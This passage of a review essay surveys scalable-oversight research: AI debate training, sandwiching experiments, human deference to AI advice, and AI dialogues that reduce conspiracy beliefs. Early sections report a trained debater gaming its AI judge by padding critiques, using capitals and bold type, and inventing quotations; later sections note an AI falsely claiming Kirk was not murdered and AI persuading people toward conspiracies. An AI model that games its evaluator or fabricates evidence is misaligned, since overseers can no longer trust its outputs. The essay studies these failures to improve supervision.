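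They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fifty words. With this weaker judge, adding a third turn, in which Alice answered Bob, improved both the judge's verdicts and Alice's accuracy. The third turn had made no difference with the normal judge, which matches the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals add little. A judge that can't work through a problem alone may benefit more from the exchange, and the same could be true of people.

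The success depended on a word limit. Bob lost reward for writing more than 50 to 150 words, depending on the experiment. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters, and invented quotations from Alice's solution when facing the weakened judge.

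In a blog post on the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they can tolerate some of this. After training, they keep only Alice's ability to write a first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so Bob may lie as long as Alice learns to write correct solutions. In the human experiments, by contrast, the debate has to improve the judgement of the person reading it. A critic that fabricates quotations could help train Alice and still mislead anyone who read the debate.

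### Average accuracy and the worst case

When experimenters assign the false statement, judges' accuracy shows how well they handle typical falsehoods, not the ones a trained debater would pick. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), which argues that what matters is robustness in the worst case, across all the claims an adversary could steer a debate towards. If a judge makes systematic errors, a dishonest debater can win by exploiting them.

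Invented numbers show how far the two cases can diverge. Suppose a judge decides 95% of debates correctly when the experimenters choose the false claims at random. A debater that can choose among 50 false claims needs only one on which the judge goes wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that there is at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The debater still has to find that claim, but it can do so by training on the judge's verdicts. Random errors are much less useful to a debater than systematic ones, because nobody can predict when a random error will happen.

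Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries might help if their members have different weaknesses, and Carro and colleagues tested this with AI judges. Enlarging a jury from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy, because the copies tended to make the same errors. Discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in juries of seven that mixed models and personas, but lowered it slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, in juries of seven copies. Diversity seems to help, though the experiment does not show whether the models or the personas were responsible. The debaters were still assigned their claims, so none of this tested a jury against a debater looking for the jury's weaknesses.

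Irving and colleagues had suggested a less demanding goal in 2018. If people judge some kinds of questions better than others, it may be enough to know which questions they cannot judge with confidence. But a trained debater might make people confident for bad reasons, and then researchers could no longer use people's confidence to identify those questions.

All the training experiments described here used AI judges, and nobody appears to have trained debaters against human ones. Khan and colleagues came closest when they tested best-of-16 selection on people, but they selected arguments using an AI model's estimates of persuasiveness, so the selection did not search for weaknesses peculiar to people. Training against people would take an enormous number of human verdicts, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider human verdicts hopelessly impractical for long tasks, where one attempt can run to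 millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

There are reasons to expect that people would be vulnerable. Kenton and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can reward convincing but wrong answers, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training will expose flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent. People may not fall for capital letters or a solution that impersonates the judge, but they could have weaknesses that AI judges lack. To start testing this more cheaply, researchers could train debaters against an AI judge, then compare how often people choose the right answer when shown debates from early and late in the training.

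## When people simply defer to the AI

Elasky and colleagues suspected that their AI judge had often accepted its critic's opinion without checking it. People can do the same, and the result may look like good judgement. Recchia and colleagues argue that this probably happened in an influential early experiment on scalable oversight, in which people working with a chatbot did far better than people alone or the chatbot alone.

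### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors would then check it. The non-experts are in the position of anyone supervising a system that knows more than they do, but here the experts can catch the mistakes.

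Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. Their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys took the place of the experts. One group of five people answered 100 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. Another five answered 100 QuALITY questions with the story at hand but only five minutes to use it. Each question had four possible answers. The researchers dropped one person from each group who had scored far above the others without help and had beaten the model.

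| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Better prompting raised the model's own scores to about 66% and 67%, still roughly ten points below those of people working with it. Participants said they tested the model by clearing its memory and asking again to see if its answers were consistent, or by turning each answer choice into a separate true-or-false question. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and looked it up in the story.

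The participants also had an advantage that a real supervisor would lack: they saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. Bowman and colleagues reported that people sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident. They presented the experiment as a proof of concept and did not think the method was good enough for supervising more capable systems.

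### How deference can beat both partners

Recchia and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for the MMLU result, the rule described earlier: people answered what they knew and copied the model on the rest. If a person knows a share k of the answers, and the AI is right on a share p of the others, this rule scores

k + (1 − k)p

With k = 0.4 and p = 0.8, a person who follows the rule answers 88 of 100 questions correctly. The AI alone would get 80 right if it were equally accurate on all the questions, and the person alone would get about 70 right by guessing between two answers on the 60 they don't know. But the AI is wrong on 12 of those 60, and the person accepts all 12 errors.

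The person does overrule the AI on the questions they know, which prevents eight errors. That is a real contribution, but it comes from knowledge the person already had and does not require any ability to assess an argument. It also shrinks as AI improves. If the AI has the same accuracy p on all questions, the pair beats it by

k(1 − p)

In the example, this rule adds 8 points. That falls to 2 points if the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, or if the questions become so hard that the person knows only 10% of the answers. The rule adds least for hard questions and capable systems, where people most need supervision methods.

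The published scores allow a rough check of this explanation. With four possible answers, a person who guesses is right a quarter of the time, so an unaided score of 57.2% on MMLU implies that people knew about 43% of the answers. If they deferred to the model on the rest, and it was right on 57.2% of those, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. People working with the model scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because questions that people cannot answer are probably harder for the model too, which would lower the prediction, while better prompting by the participants would raise it. But the calculation shows that the MMLU gain could have occurred without anyone catching an error by questioning the model.

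On QuALITY, the same calculation predicts about 72%, but people scored 76.8%, perhaps because they could check the model's claims against the story.

### Evidence from the transcripts

To look for signs of the rule, Recchia and colleagues obtained transcripts of the conversations and of a replication that used a stronger model. On MMLU, people did worse after longer conversations, the opposite of what one might expect if careful questioning had produced the gains. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one (p = 0.013). Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of being right, and people were most accurate when they sent no messages at all. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference in either set of transcripts.

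This fits the rule, because people who already know an answer don't need to ask, and people who defer can stop after one question. On QuALITY, nobody could know the answers in advance, so the part of the rule about already knowing the answer would have been little use.

But the evidence is indirect. Hard questions lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, so the same pattern could appear even if questioning the model helped. A better test would count how often a person's final answer matched the model's on questions they could not answer alone. The original experiment does not allow this, because participants answered one set of 100 questions alone and a different set with the model. So Recchia and colleagues say only that the rule probably contributed to the result.

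### A chatbot that is right three times out of four

Their own experiments used questions on which prior knowledge would be little help. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. Each had two possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI, when asked directly, was right on exactly 75% of them. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

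In the first experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four questions, one in each of four subjects. For each question, they gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The instructions included the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended. Before the conversation, half the participants also read an AI-written argument for each answer.

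People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the conversation. They would have scored 75% by copying the AI's direct answer every time, and the difference between 71% and 75% is statistically significant (p = 0.007). Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but this difference is not reliable.

People depended on the AI more than the average shows. Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the AI's direct answer was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues report that 72 of them, about 38%, still answered it correctly. On the other questions, participants must have been right about 82% of the time. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people had caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. So some people did find errors by questioning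 the AI, though they would have fewer contradictions to find if it were consistently wrong.

People who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong (p < 0.001) and moved less towards the AI's answer in general. This test was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that reading a case for each answer can weaken deference even when the advocates never reply to each other.

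### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people more time and better ways to check the AI's answers. The 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, earned $17.50 for each of 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability that each answer was right, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and gave a second estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes searching the web, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. For a question about translating "cry" into Lojban, the suggestions included checking the exact meanings of the two candidate verbs.

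The suggestions did not improve accuracy. People who received them were right on 73% of questions, and the others on 74% (p = 0.19). Neither group beat the AI, which was right on 75%. Among the first 67 people, those with suggestions did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%). This difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer.

Poor suggestions may be partly to blame. Specialists reviewed the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against guided research in general, but it shows how hard it is to find a system's mistakes by following its own research suggestions.

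Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The researchers recruited this group separately and it is very small, so its average is uncertain. Still, scores varied more without the AI, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 points with it. If everybody had copied the AI, everybody would have scored 75%, so frequent deference would produce a narrow spread like this, close to that score.

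### Growing surer of wrong answers

People became more confident in the AI's answer when they read it, and their confidence rose further after their research. It rose even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. In their notes, participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

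Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But trusting an answer more after finding no contradiction can also be reasonable. Suppose the AI is right on 75 of 100 questions, and that research exposes 10 of its 25 errors and never casts doubt on a right answer. On the other 90 questions, someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence from 75% to 75/90, or 83%, even though the AI is wrong on 15 of them.

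But this defence doesn't explain why participants grew surer of wrong answers on average. On the 10 errors that research exposes, confidence should drop to zero, so across all 25 wrong answers it should average 50%, well below the initial 75%. More generally, a person who starts with accurate probabilities and weighs evidence correctly will not, on average, grow surer of false answers. The participants may have searched mainly for support, or treated weak support as strong. Some may have trusted the AI too little at first, or found web pages that made the same mistake as the AI. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and only the first two are clearly confirmation bias.

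### How experiments can expose deference

In consultancy, the adviser is wrong half the time, so deferring to it is no better than guessing. But people normally consult AI systems because they expect them to be right, so this control differs from the situation it is meant to represent. Recchia and colleagues wanted to know how that expectation affects judgement. A bad record doesn't necessarily stop people from deferring, either. When participants in the study by Jones and colleagues got no feedback on their answers, they followed an always-wrong AI 48% of the time.

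A second method keeps the adviser realistic but scores people separately on the questions it gets right and those it gets wrong. Someone who always copies the adviser then scores 100% on the first set and zero on the second. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but only the first gain was statistically significant.

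Xu and colleagues also measured how much people could have added to the model's accuracy. The model was wrong and the majority of people were right on 8.9% of the test questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have improved on the model by at most 8.9 percentage points. Choosing based on how confident each was improved on it by 0.4 points.

A third method is to include a group that sees only the AI's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran ten versions of a fact-checking task, including one with no help and one with the verdict alone. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and the main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was unsure.

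Seeing only the AI's verdict made people more accurate when it was right and did not make them statistically significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's evidence and reasoning brought accuracy to 86% on sentences where the AI was right, but pushed it significantly below the unaided level on sentences where the AI was wrong. The explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them tell when to follow it.

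People did best when they saw only search results and quotations from web pages, with no reasoning or verdict. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not lower it where the AI was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). Quotations without arguments had also worked best in the hidden-story experiments. Another group saw two full AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts, a debate without replies. The reports neither helped nor harmed them, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them.

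In a later round, when the same pool of people had more practice, seeing quotations as evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Seeing the AI's full report, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were working alone.

Scoring the AI's right and wrong answers separately also helps to distinguish two faults. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally divides a person's losses into those from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and those from failing to tell when it is the better source. A person who defers on every question they cannot answer may be following the AI about as often as they should. Their losses then come from the second fault, and telling them to trust the AI less would only make them reject more right answers.

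### Is deference a mistake?

Deferring to the AI is often sensible for someone who just wants the right answer. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people would have gained four points by copying the AI and ignoring their own doubts. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the philosophical case, known as the track-record argument. If a source is reliably more accurate than you are, you will be right most often by replacing your own reasons with its verdict. If you weigh your reasons against the verdict instead, you will sometimes reject it, and you will usually be wrong when you do.

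Lange accepts the argument only in part. Even a very reliable source can miss something the user knows, and an AI system seldom shows the hesitation or doubt that might warn a patient about a doctor. Lange thinks people should defer by default, except when the question lies outside the field in which the system has been tested, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or the person has a reason that the system probably did not consider.

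People can apply these conditions only if they notice when one holds, and that may be hard with an AI at hand. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice became almost entirely unwilling to say they didn't know, even though the advice was usually wrong.

The track-record argument also depends on somebody having checked the record independently, which is a supervisor's job. Deference can be reasonable for a user, but it defeats the purpose of supervision. If raters accept whatever they cannot assess, their ratings will reward the system's errors, and its measured accuracy will be too high.

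For this reason, Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any new method with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it thinks is right. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a supervision method had beaten open consultancy. The human experiments in which debate did better than consultancy did not test the open form, because the experimenters assigned the consultants' answers.

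## Conversations about conspiracy beliefs, with one ingredient removed at a time

In the experiments on deference, most people had no firm answer of their own, so they gave up little by accepting the AI's. Someone who believes that the moon landing was faked already has an answer, and often a list of reasons for it. Since 2024, several experiments have found that a short conversation with an AI system weakens such beliefs, which many psychologists have thought almost immune to evidence because they satisfy a need for certainty or control. The effect is large enough for researchers to remove parts of the conversation one at a time and see which are needed.

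### The 2024 study and its correction

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) reports the first of these experiments. In it, 2,190 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory described the theory in their own words and gave the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each person's answer into a single statement, and they rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then spent three rounds trying to talk people in the treatment group out of their belief. It had their reasons, so it could respond to those instead of arguing against the theory in general. A control group talked with the model about a neutral topic. Afterwards everyone rated the same statement again.

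The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in the other, which is roughly a fifth of the starting level. The researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no significant return towards the original belief. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

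In 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described, and a coding error had added spliced rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results with the same direction and significance, and about the same size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

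Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a corrected data archive in September 2026. The primary analyses now cover 2,044 believers with ratings from both before and after the conversation, about 7% fewer than in the paper. The archive's description still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. *Just the Facts* later analysed 2,055 people from the same two experiments and found effects of 17.0 and 12.8 points, close to the original figures. The correction matters for reproducing exact values but hardly changes the main result.

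### Taking the conversation apart

The 2024 experiments compared a whole conversation with none, so they could not show why the conversation worked. Costello and colleagues designed *Just the Facts* to find out. Its first study had 1,290 participants, who each named a conspiracy theory and rated their belief in it at 50 or higher, with an average of 82. The researchers randomly assigned them to a baseline conversation, which copied the 2024 one, or to one of seven variants. GPT-4 argued with the participants in all eight conditions.

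Five variants changed the conversation itself, and the other two checked the measurement. In one of those two, people gave their first rating earlier, because explaining a belief might make them doubt it before the AI replies. The other left people's evidence out of the statement they rated. When the statement included that evidence, as it often did, someone who conceded a detail might give a lower rating while still believing the theory.

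| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief | Started above 50 and ended below it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9 points | 16.5% |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points | 17.5% |
| Participants told it is a debate | 11.9 points | 15.0% |
| Participants told the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points | 14.8% |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 points | 19.5% |
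| Rated statement leaves out the person's evidence | 13.3 points | 19.0% |
| First rating comes before the person explains their evidence | 10.3 points | 20.3% |
| AI forbidden to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points | 5.7% |

Only the last variant clearly differed from the baseline. Adjusted for people's first ratings, its effect was 7.2 points smaller, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 11.4.

The similar results for the other six variants are weaker evidence than they seem, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, which is over half the baseline effect. If warning people about the AI's aim had removed a third of the effect, the study would probably have missed it. The warned group kept an estimated 84% of the effect, with an interval from 49% to 125%. On average, the six variants differ from the baseline by 0.6 points, with an interval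 from 2.1 points worse to 3.3 better. This makes it unlikely that most of them reduce the effect much, though the average could hide one that does.

This study also had no group that talked about something unrelated, so part of each fall in ratings might have happened anyway. In the second study, people who had an unrelated chat lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. Subtracting this from the first study's results leaves 9.5 points for the baseline version and 2.4 for the version without evidence or reasoning. By this rough estimate, evidence and reasoning account for about three quarters of the effect, compared with two thirds before the subtraction.

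### A verdict without reasons

The AI that could not use evidence still had to make clear that it considered the theory false. People in this condition therefore got its verdict and three rounds of conversation, but almost no reasons. The model used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions.

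If people adopted the AI's view because it was the AI's, their belief should have fallen about as far as in the baseline. It fell much less, which suggests that deference and conversation alone do little to change the mind of someone who already holds the opposite view. But the AI's approach may also have put people off. An AI that keeps avoiding the evidence may look evasive, and a sceptic may resent being told to think of the victims. In one of the researchers' analyses, belief fell slightly less when the AI relied more on empathy and talk of harm. Experiments that give people only an answer, without a conversation, avoid these problems.

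The instructions also banned, all together, counterevidence, alternative explanations, critical thinking and reasoning of any kind, so the result does not show whether facts mattered more than logic. The paper's title makes the finding on this point sound a little clearer than it is.

None of the conditions offered facts without a verdict, either. The AI that was supposed only to inform was told to explain which claims were true or false and what this meant for the theory as a whole. It was not trying to persuade, but people could still adopt its conclusion. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, which did separate facts from verdicts, people judged best when they saw evidence without a verdict.

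Costello and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which they grouped into five families. Belief fell by about 4.9 points more for each standard deviation of extra reliance on facts and evidence, and by 3.2 points more for citing sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. These are only correlations and may not be causal. An AI system may find better evidence against some theories than others, and the theories with better evidence against them may be easier to give up for other reasons.

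In the second study, people who reported having heard many arguments against their belief changed about as much as the rest. The AI should have had less effect on them if it worked by telling people things they had never heard. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on matching the evidence to a particular person's reasons, not on the amount of evidence. Consistent with this, belief fell at least as far when the AI gave short replies, with half as many words and a third fewer factual claims.

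### One message instead of a conversation

The second study tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. It used GPT-5.2 and divided 903 believers into three groups. The first had the full three-round dialogue, the second read a single message tailored to their reasons for believing, and the third had an unrelated conversation about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

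| Group | People | Fall in belief | Fall minus that of the unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 336 | 14.6 points | 13.2 points |
| Single message | 364 | 11.8 points | 10.4 points |
| Unrelated chat | 203 | 1.4 points | |

The share of the effect that the single message keeps is

(11.8 − 1.4) / (14.6 − 1.4) = 10.4 / 13.2 ≈ 79%

The 95% interval for this share runs from 58% to 101%, so the later turns of the dialogue could contribute anywhere from two fifths of the effect to nothing. The researchers put the probability that the dialogue was better at 97%, but the probability that it was better by more than five points at only 7%. Their preregistered test of the difference gives p = 0.08. Further conversation most likely helps somewhat.

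More people dropped out of the dialogue group (5.1%) than the single-message group (0.8%). If those who left were less likely to change their minds, their absence would inflate the dialogue's average effect. Counting every dropout as unchanged reduces the effect to 12.5 points for the dialogue and 10.3 points for the single message, which is 82% of the dialogue's effect.

Scoring people by which side of 50 they end up on is closer to the accuracy measure in the debate experiments. Among those who started above 50, 23.1% finished below it after the dialogue, 16.8% after the single message and 1.5% after the unrelated chat. With the 1.5% subtracted from both, as before, the single message has about 71% of the dialogue's effect. That is slightly lower than the first estimate, but well within its uncertainty.

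It is less clear what the extra turns add. People in the dialogue could object and ask questions, but they also read three messages instead of one. The additional text may not be the reason, since shortening the replies did no visible harm in the short-reply variant. Even the single message is partly an exchange, because the AI is answering a view the person has already explained.

### Why the shares do not divide up the effect

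Attributing 79% of the effect to the message and 21% to the conversation would be correct only if the two worked independently and their effects added up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system's verdict alone lowers belief by 5 points, evidence alone lowers it by 8, and both together lower it by 10. Removing the verdict then reduces the effect by 2 points, and removing the evidence reduces it by 5. These reductions add up to only 7 of the 10 points, because either ingredient can partly replace the other. Now suppose that evidence works only if people trust its source. Either ingredient alone might lower belief by 1 point, and both together by 10. Removing either one then reduces the effect by 9 points, and the reductions add up to 18, well above the full effect of 10.

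Adding further conversation to a tailored message raised the effect by about a quarter, from 10.4 to 13.2 points. Judging from the first study, conversation without good reasons probably does much less. Researchers would have to vary evidence, source and conversation in every combination to measure how they interact. Costello and colleagues removed them one at a time, and acknowledge that they could have missed smaller contributions from conversation or trust.

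### An AI presented as a human expert

Trust in AI does seem to contribute. Costello and colleagues combined their second study with the two experiments from 2024 and found that the conversation works on people who distrust AI, but less well. The effect was about 10.7 points for people with low trust (one standard deviation below average), 14.1 for those with average trust and 17.4 for those with high trust. The researchers didn't assign trust at random, so people who trust AI may also differ in other ways.

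A more direct test is to change who people think they are talking to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they would talk to an AI system and others that they would talk to an expert. Both groups actually talked to GPT-4o, which argued against their belief for two rounds. The researchers also varied whether it wrote in a human-like style. About half the participants had named a conspiracy theory, and the rest had named another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

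Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. In comments at the end, 45% of the people who had received the "expert" label clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI system, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI system did not change the result. More people abandoned the study in the expert condition (47.5%) than in the AI condition (42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

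Boissin and colleagues conclude that participants were persuaded by the facts and that a human with the same facts could persuade them equally well. Their experiment makes it unlikely that the effect depends on machines having special authority. But experts have authority too, so some participants may have deferred to a machine and others to an expert, with the same result. Telling participants that the arguments came from a stranger with no particular knowledge would have been a harder test.

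Even then, the effects of information and trust would be hard to separate. In *Just the Facts*, the AI claimed that the flag on the moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. People who change their minds after reading this have assessed a reason rather than copied a verdict, but unless they look it up, they are taking the AI's word that the rod existed. The hidden-story debates solved this problem by having a program verify quotations. These conversations have no comparable check, so a reader who cannot tell a true supporting fact from an invented one would find both persuasive.

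### A conversation or a fact sheet

If facts account for most of the effect, a plain list of them might be enough. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared such a list with a conversation. The researchers ran one experiment days after a gunman shot and injured Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In all, 1,514 participants held a conspiratorial belief about one of the events.

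In each experiment, half of the participants were assigned to a conversation of at least five rounds with a Google Gemini model, whose instructions contained facts from news reports. A quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event, with citations from news organisations. The remaining quarter chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic. The paper reports the dialogue's advantage over the fact sheet and its advantage over the unrelated chat. The difference between these two figures is the effect of the fact sheet compared with the unrelated chat.

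| Rating (0 to 100) | Event | Dialogue compared with unrelated chat | Dialogue compared with fact sheet | Fact sheet compared with unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own theory | Trump | 7.0 points | 5.6 points | 1.4 points |
| | Kirk | 7.5 points | 6.5 points | 1.0 point |
| "There is a cover-up or conspiracy" | Trump | 7.0 points | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| | Kirk | 7.5 points | 5.9 points | 1.5 points |
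| Hidden or undisclosed factors | Trump | 7.6 points | 4.5 points | 3.1 points |
| | Kirk | 7.6 points | 6.2 points | 1.4 points |

New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports, citing Cornell University, that the chatbot was roughly five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. This comparison comes from the first two rows (7.0 against 1.4, and 7.5 against 1.0). The ratio is very unstable because the fact sheet's effect is so close to zero, and it also depends on the question. When people in the Trump experiment rated whether there had been a cover-up, the dialogue was less than twice as effective as the fact sheet, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

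The larger problem is that the two groups differed in more than one respect. The fact sheet was the same for everyone, while the AI responded to each person's own theory and reasons. People could also reply to the AI, and it argued for a conclusion, whereas the sheet only listed facts. The dialogue's advantage could therefore come from the tailoring, the exchange, the argument, or some combination of them.

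A third group that read one tailored message would have separated the effect of tailoring from that of back-and-forth conversation. *Just the Facts* had such a group, though with different theories and a different model, and the single message kept 79% of the dialogue's effect. If the same share held here, one tailored message would have lowered belief in people's own theories by about 5.5 to 6 points, compared with 1 to 1.5 for the fact sheet. Most of the dialogue's advantage would then come from addressing what the person believes. This is a guess that applies one experiment's result to another, but it fits the earlier evidence better than the idea that conversation itself persuades.

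The Trump experiment also tests whether AI can persuade when facts are scarce. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, so the AI relied less on evidence and rational argument than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more often urged caution, asked questions or referred people to credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the AI argued much as it did about older theories. Yet the effect was almost the same in both experiments, about seven points. This suggests that an AI system can persuade without a large store of facts. It is consistent with the weak result for the AI forbidden to reason, because pointing out that nobody has evidence of a plot is still giving a reason.

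The Kirk experiment is the stronger of the two. The researchers preregistered its main analyses, but not the Trump experiment's. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the dialogue, compared with three from the unrelated chat and none from the fact-sheet group. The researchers counted dropouts' beliefs as unchanged. Under worst-case assumptions about dropouts, the dialogue's advantage over the fact sheet is no longer certain in the Trump experiment, but it holds in the Kirk experiment.

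The researchers also tested whether the conversations affected beliefs about later events. When police found a second gunman near Trump two months after the first attack, 270 of the original believers answered a new survey. Those who had talked with the AI about the first attack had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, a similar follow-up with 872 people about a church shooting in Michigan found no such difference.

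### Does less belief mean better judgement?

In all these experiments, a fall in belief counts as a success. That is reasonable for a claim such as a faked moon landing, but the researchers mostly presumed that the beliefs were false without checking each one. In *Just the Facts*, they instructed the AI to argue against whatever theory the person named. If someone had named a real conspiracy, such as Watergate, talking them out of it would have counted as a success.

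The problem is worse for recent events. Days after the Trump shooting, the gunman's motive was unknown, so a person who suspected "hidden or undisclosed factors" was not obviously wrong, and it is unclear what rating a well-informed reader should have given. The AI also wrongly claimed in 34 of the Kirk conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. Seven of those conversations were with people who held a conspiratorial belief.

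The selection of participants also limits the results. Almost everyone began by leaning towards belief in the conspiracy theory, so the experiments could show people being corrected but not people being misled. An AI system that could talk people out of true and false beliefs equally well would have produced the same results. The experiments therefore cannot measure a truth advantage. This matters in practice because similar conversations can also increase belief in conspiracy theories, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

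The ratings are also self-reported, so some people may have lowered theirs to please the researchers or to be polite to the AI. The version without evidence is a good argument against this, because the AI openly disagreed with people there too, yet their ratings barely moved. The two-month follow-up in 2024 also makes mere politeness unlikely. But a real change in belief can still be partial. After the full dialogue in *Just the Facts*, the average rating was 66, and more than three quarters of the people who had started above 50 still did not think their theory was more likely false than true.

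Most of the removal tests used GPT-4, and only the comparison between dialogue and a single message used GPT-5.2. The baseline effect was larger with the newer model (14.6 points against 10.9), but the participants also differed, so the model may not be the reason. A more capable system might persuade people without evidence in ways GPT-4 did not, or make better use of the later turns in a conversation. To learn whether such a system also improves judgement, researchers would need to include people whose beliefs are true and have the AI argue against those beliefs too.

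## Bare answers, conversations and human advisers compared

In the conversations about conspiracy theories, the AI almost always argued for what the researchers took to be the truth. Jones and colleagues published four experiments in November 2026 in which AI systems also argued for wrong answers. The experiments used short reasoning questions with known answers, and the adviser argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Jones and colleagues varied how often the adviser had been right before, whether participants found out the right answers, whether the adviser gave reasons, and whether it was an AI system or a person.

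### Learning whom to trust

The design comes from earlier psychology experiments on the "judge-adviser system", which also compare a person's decisions before and after advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. They also found that people quickly form a view of an adviser, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

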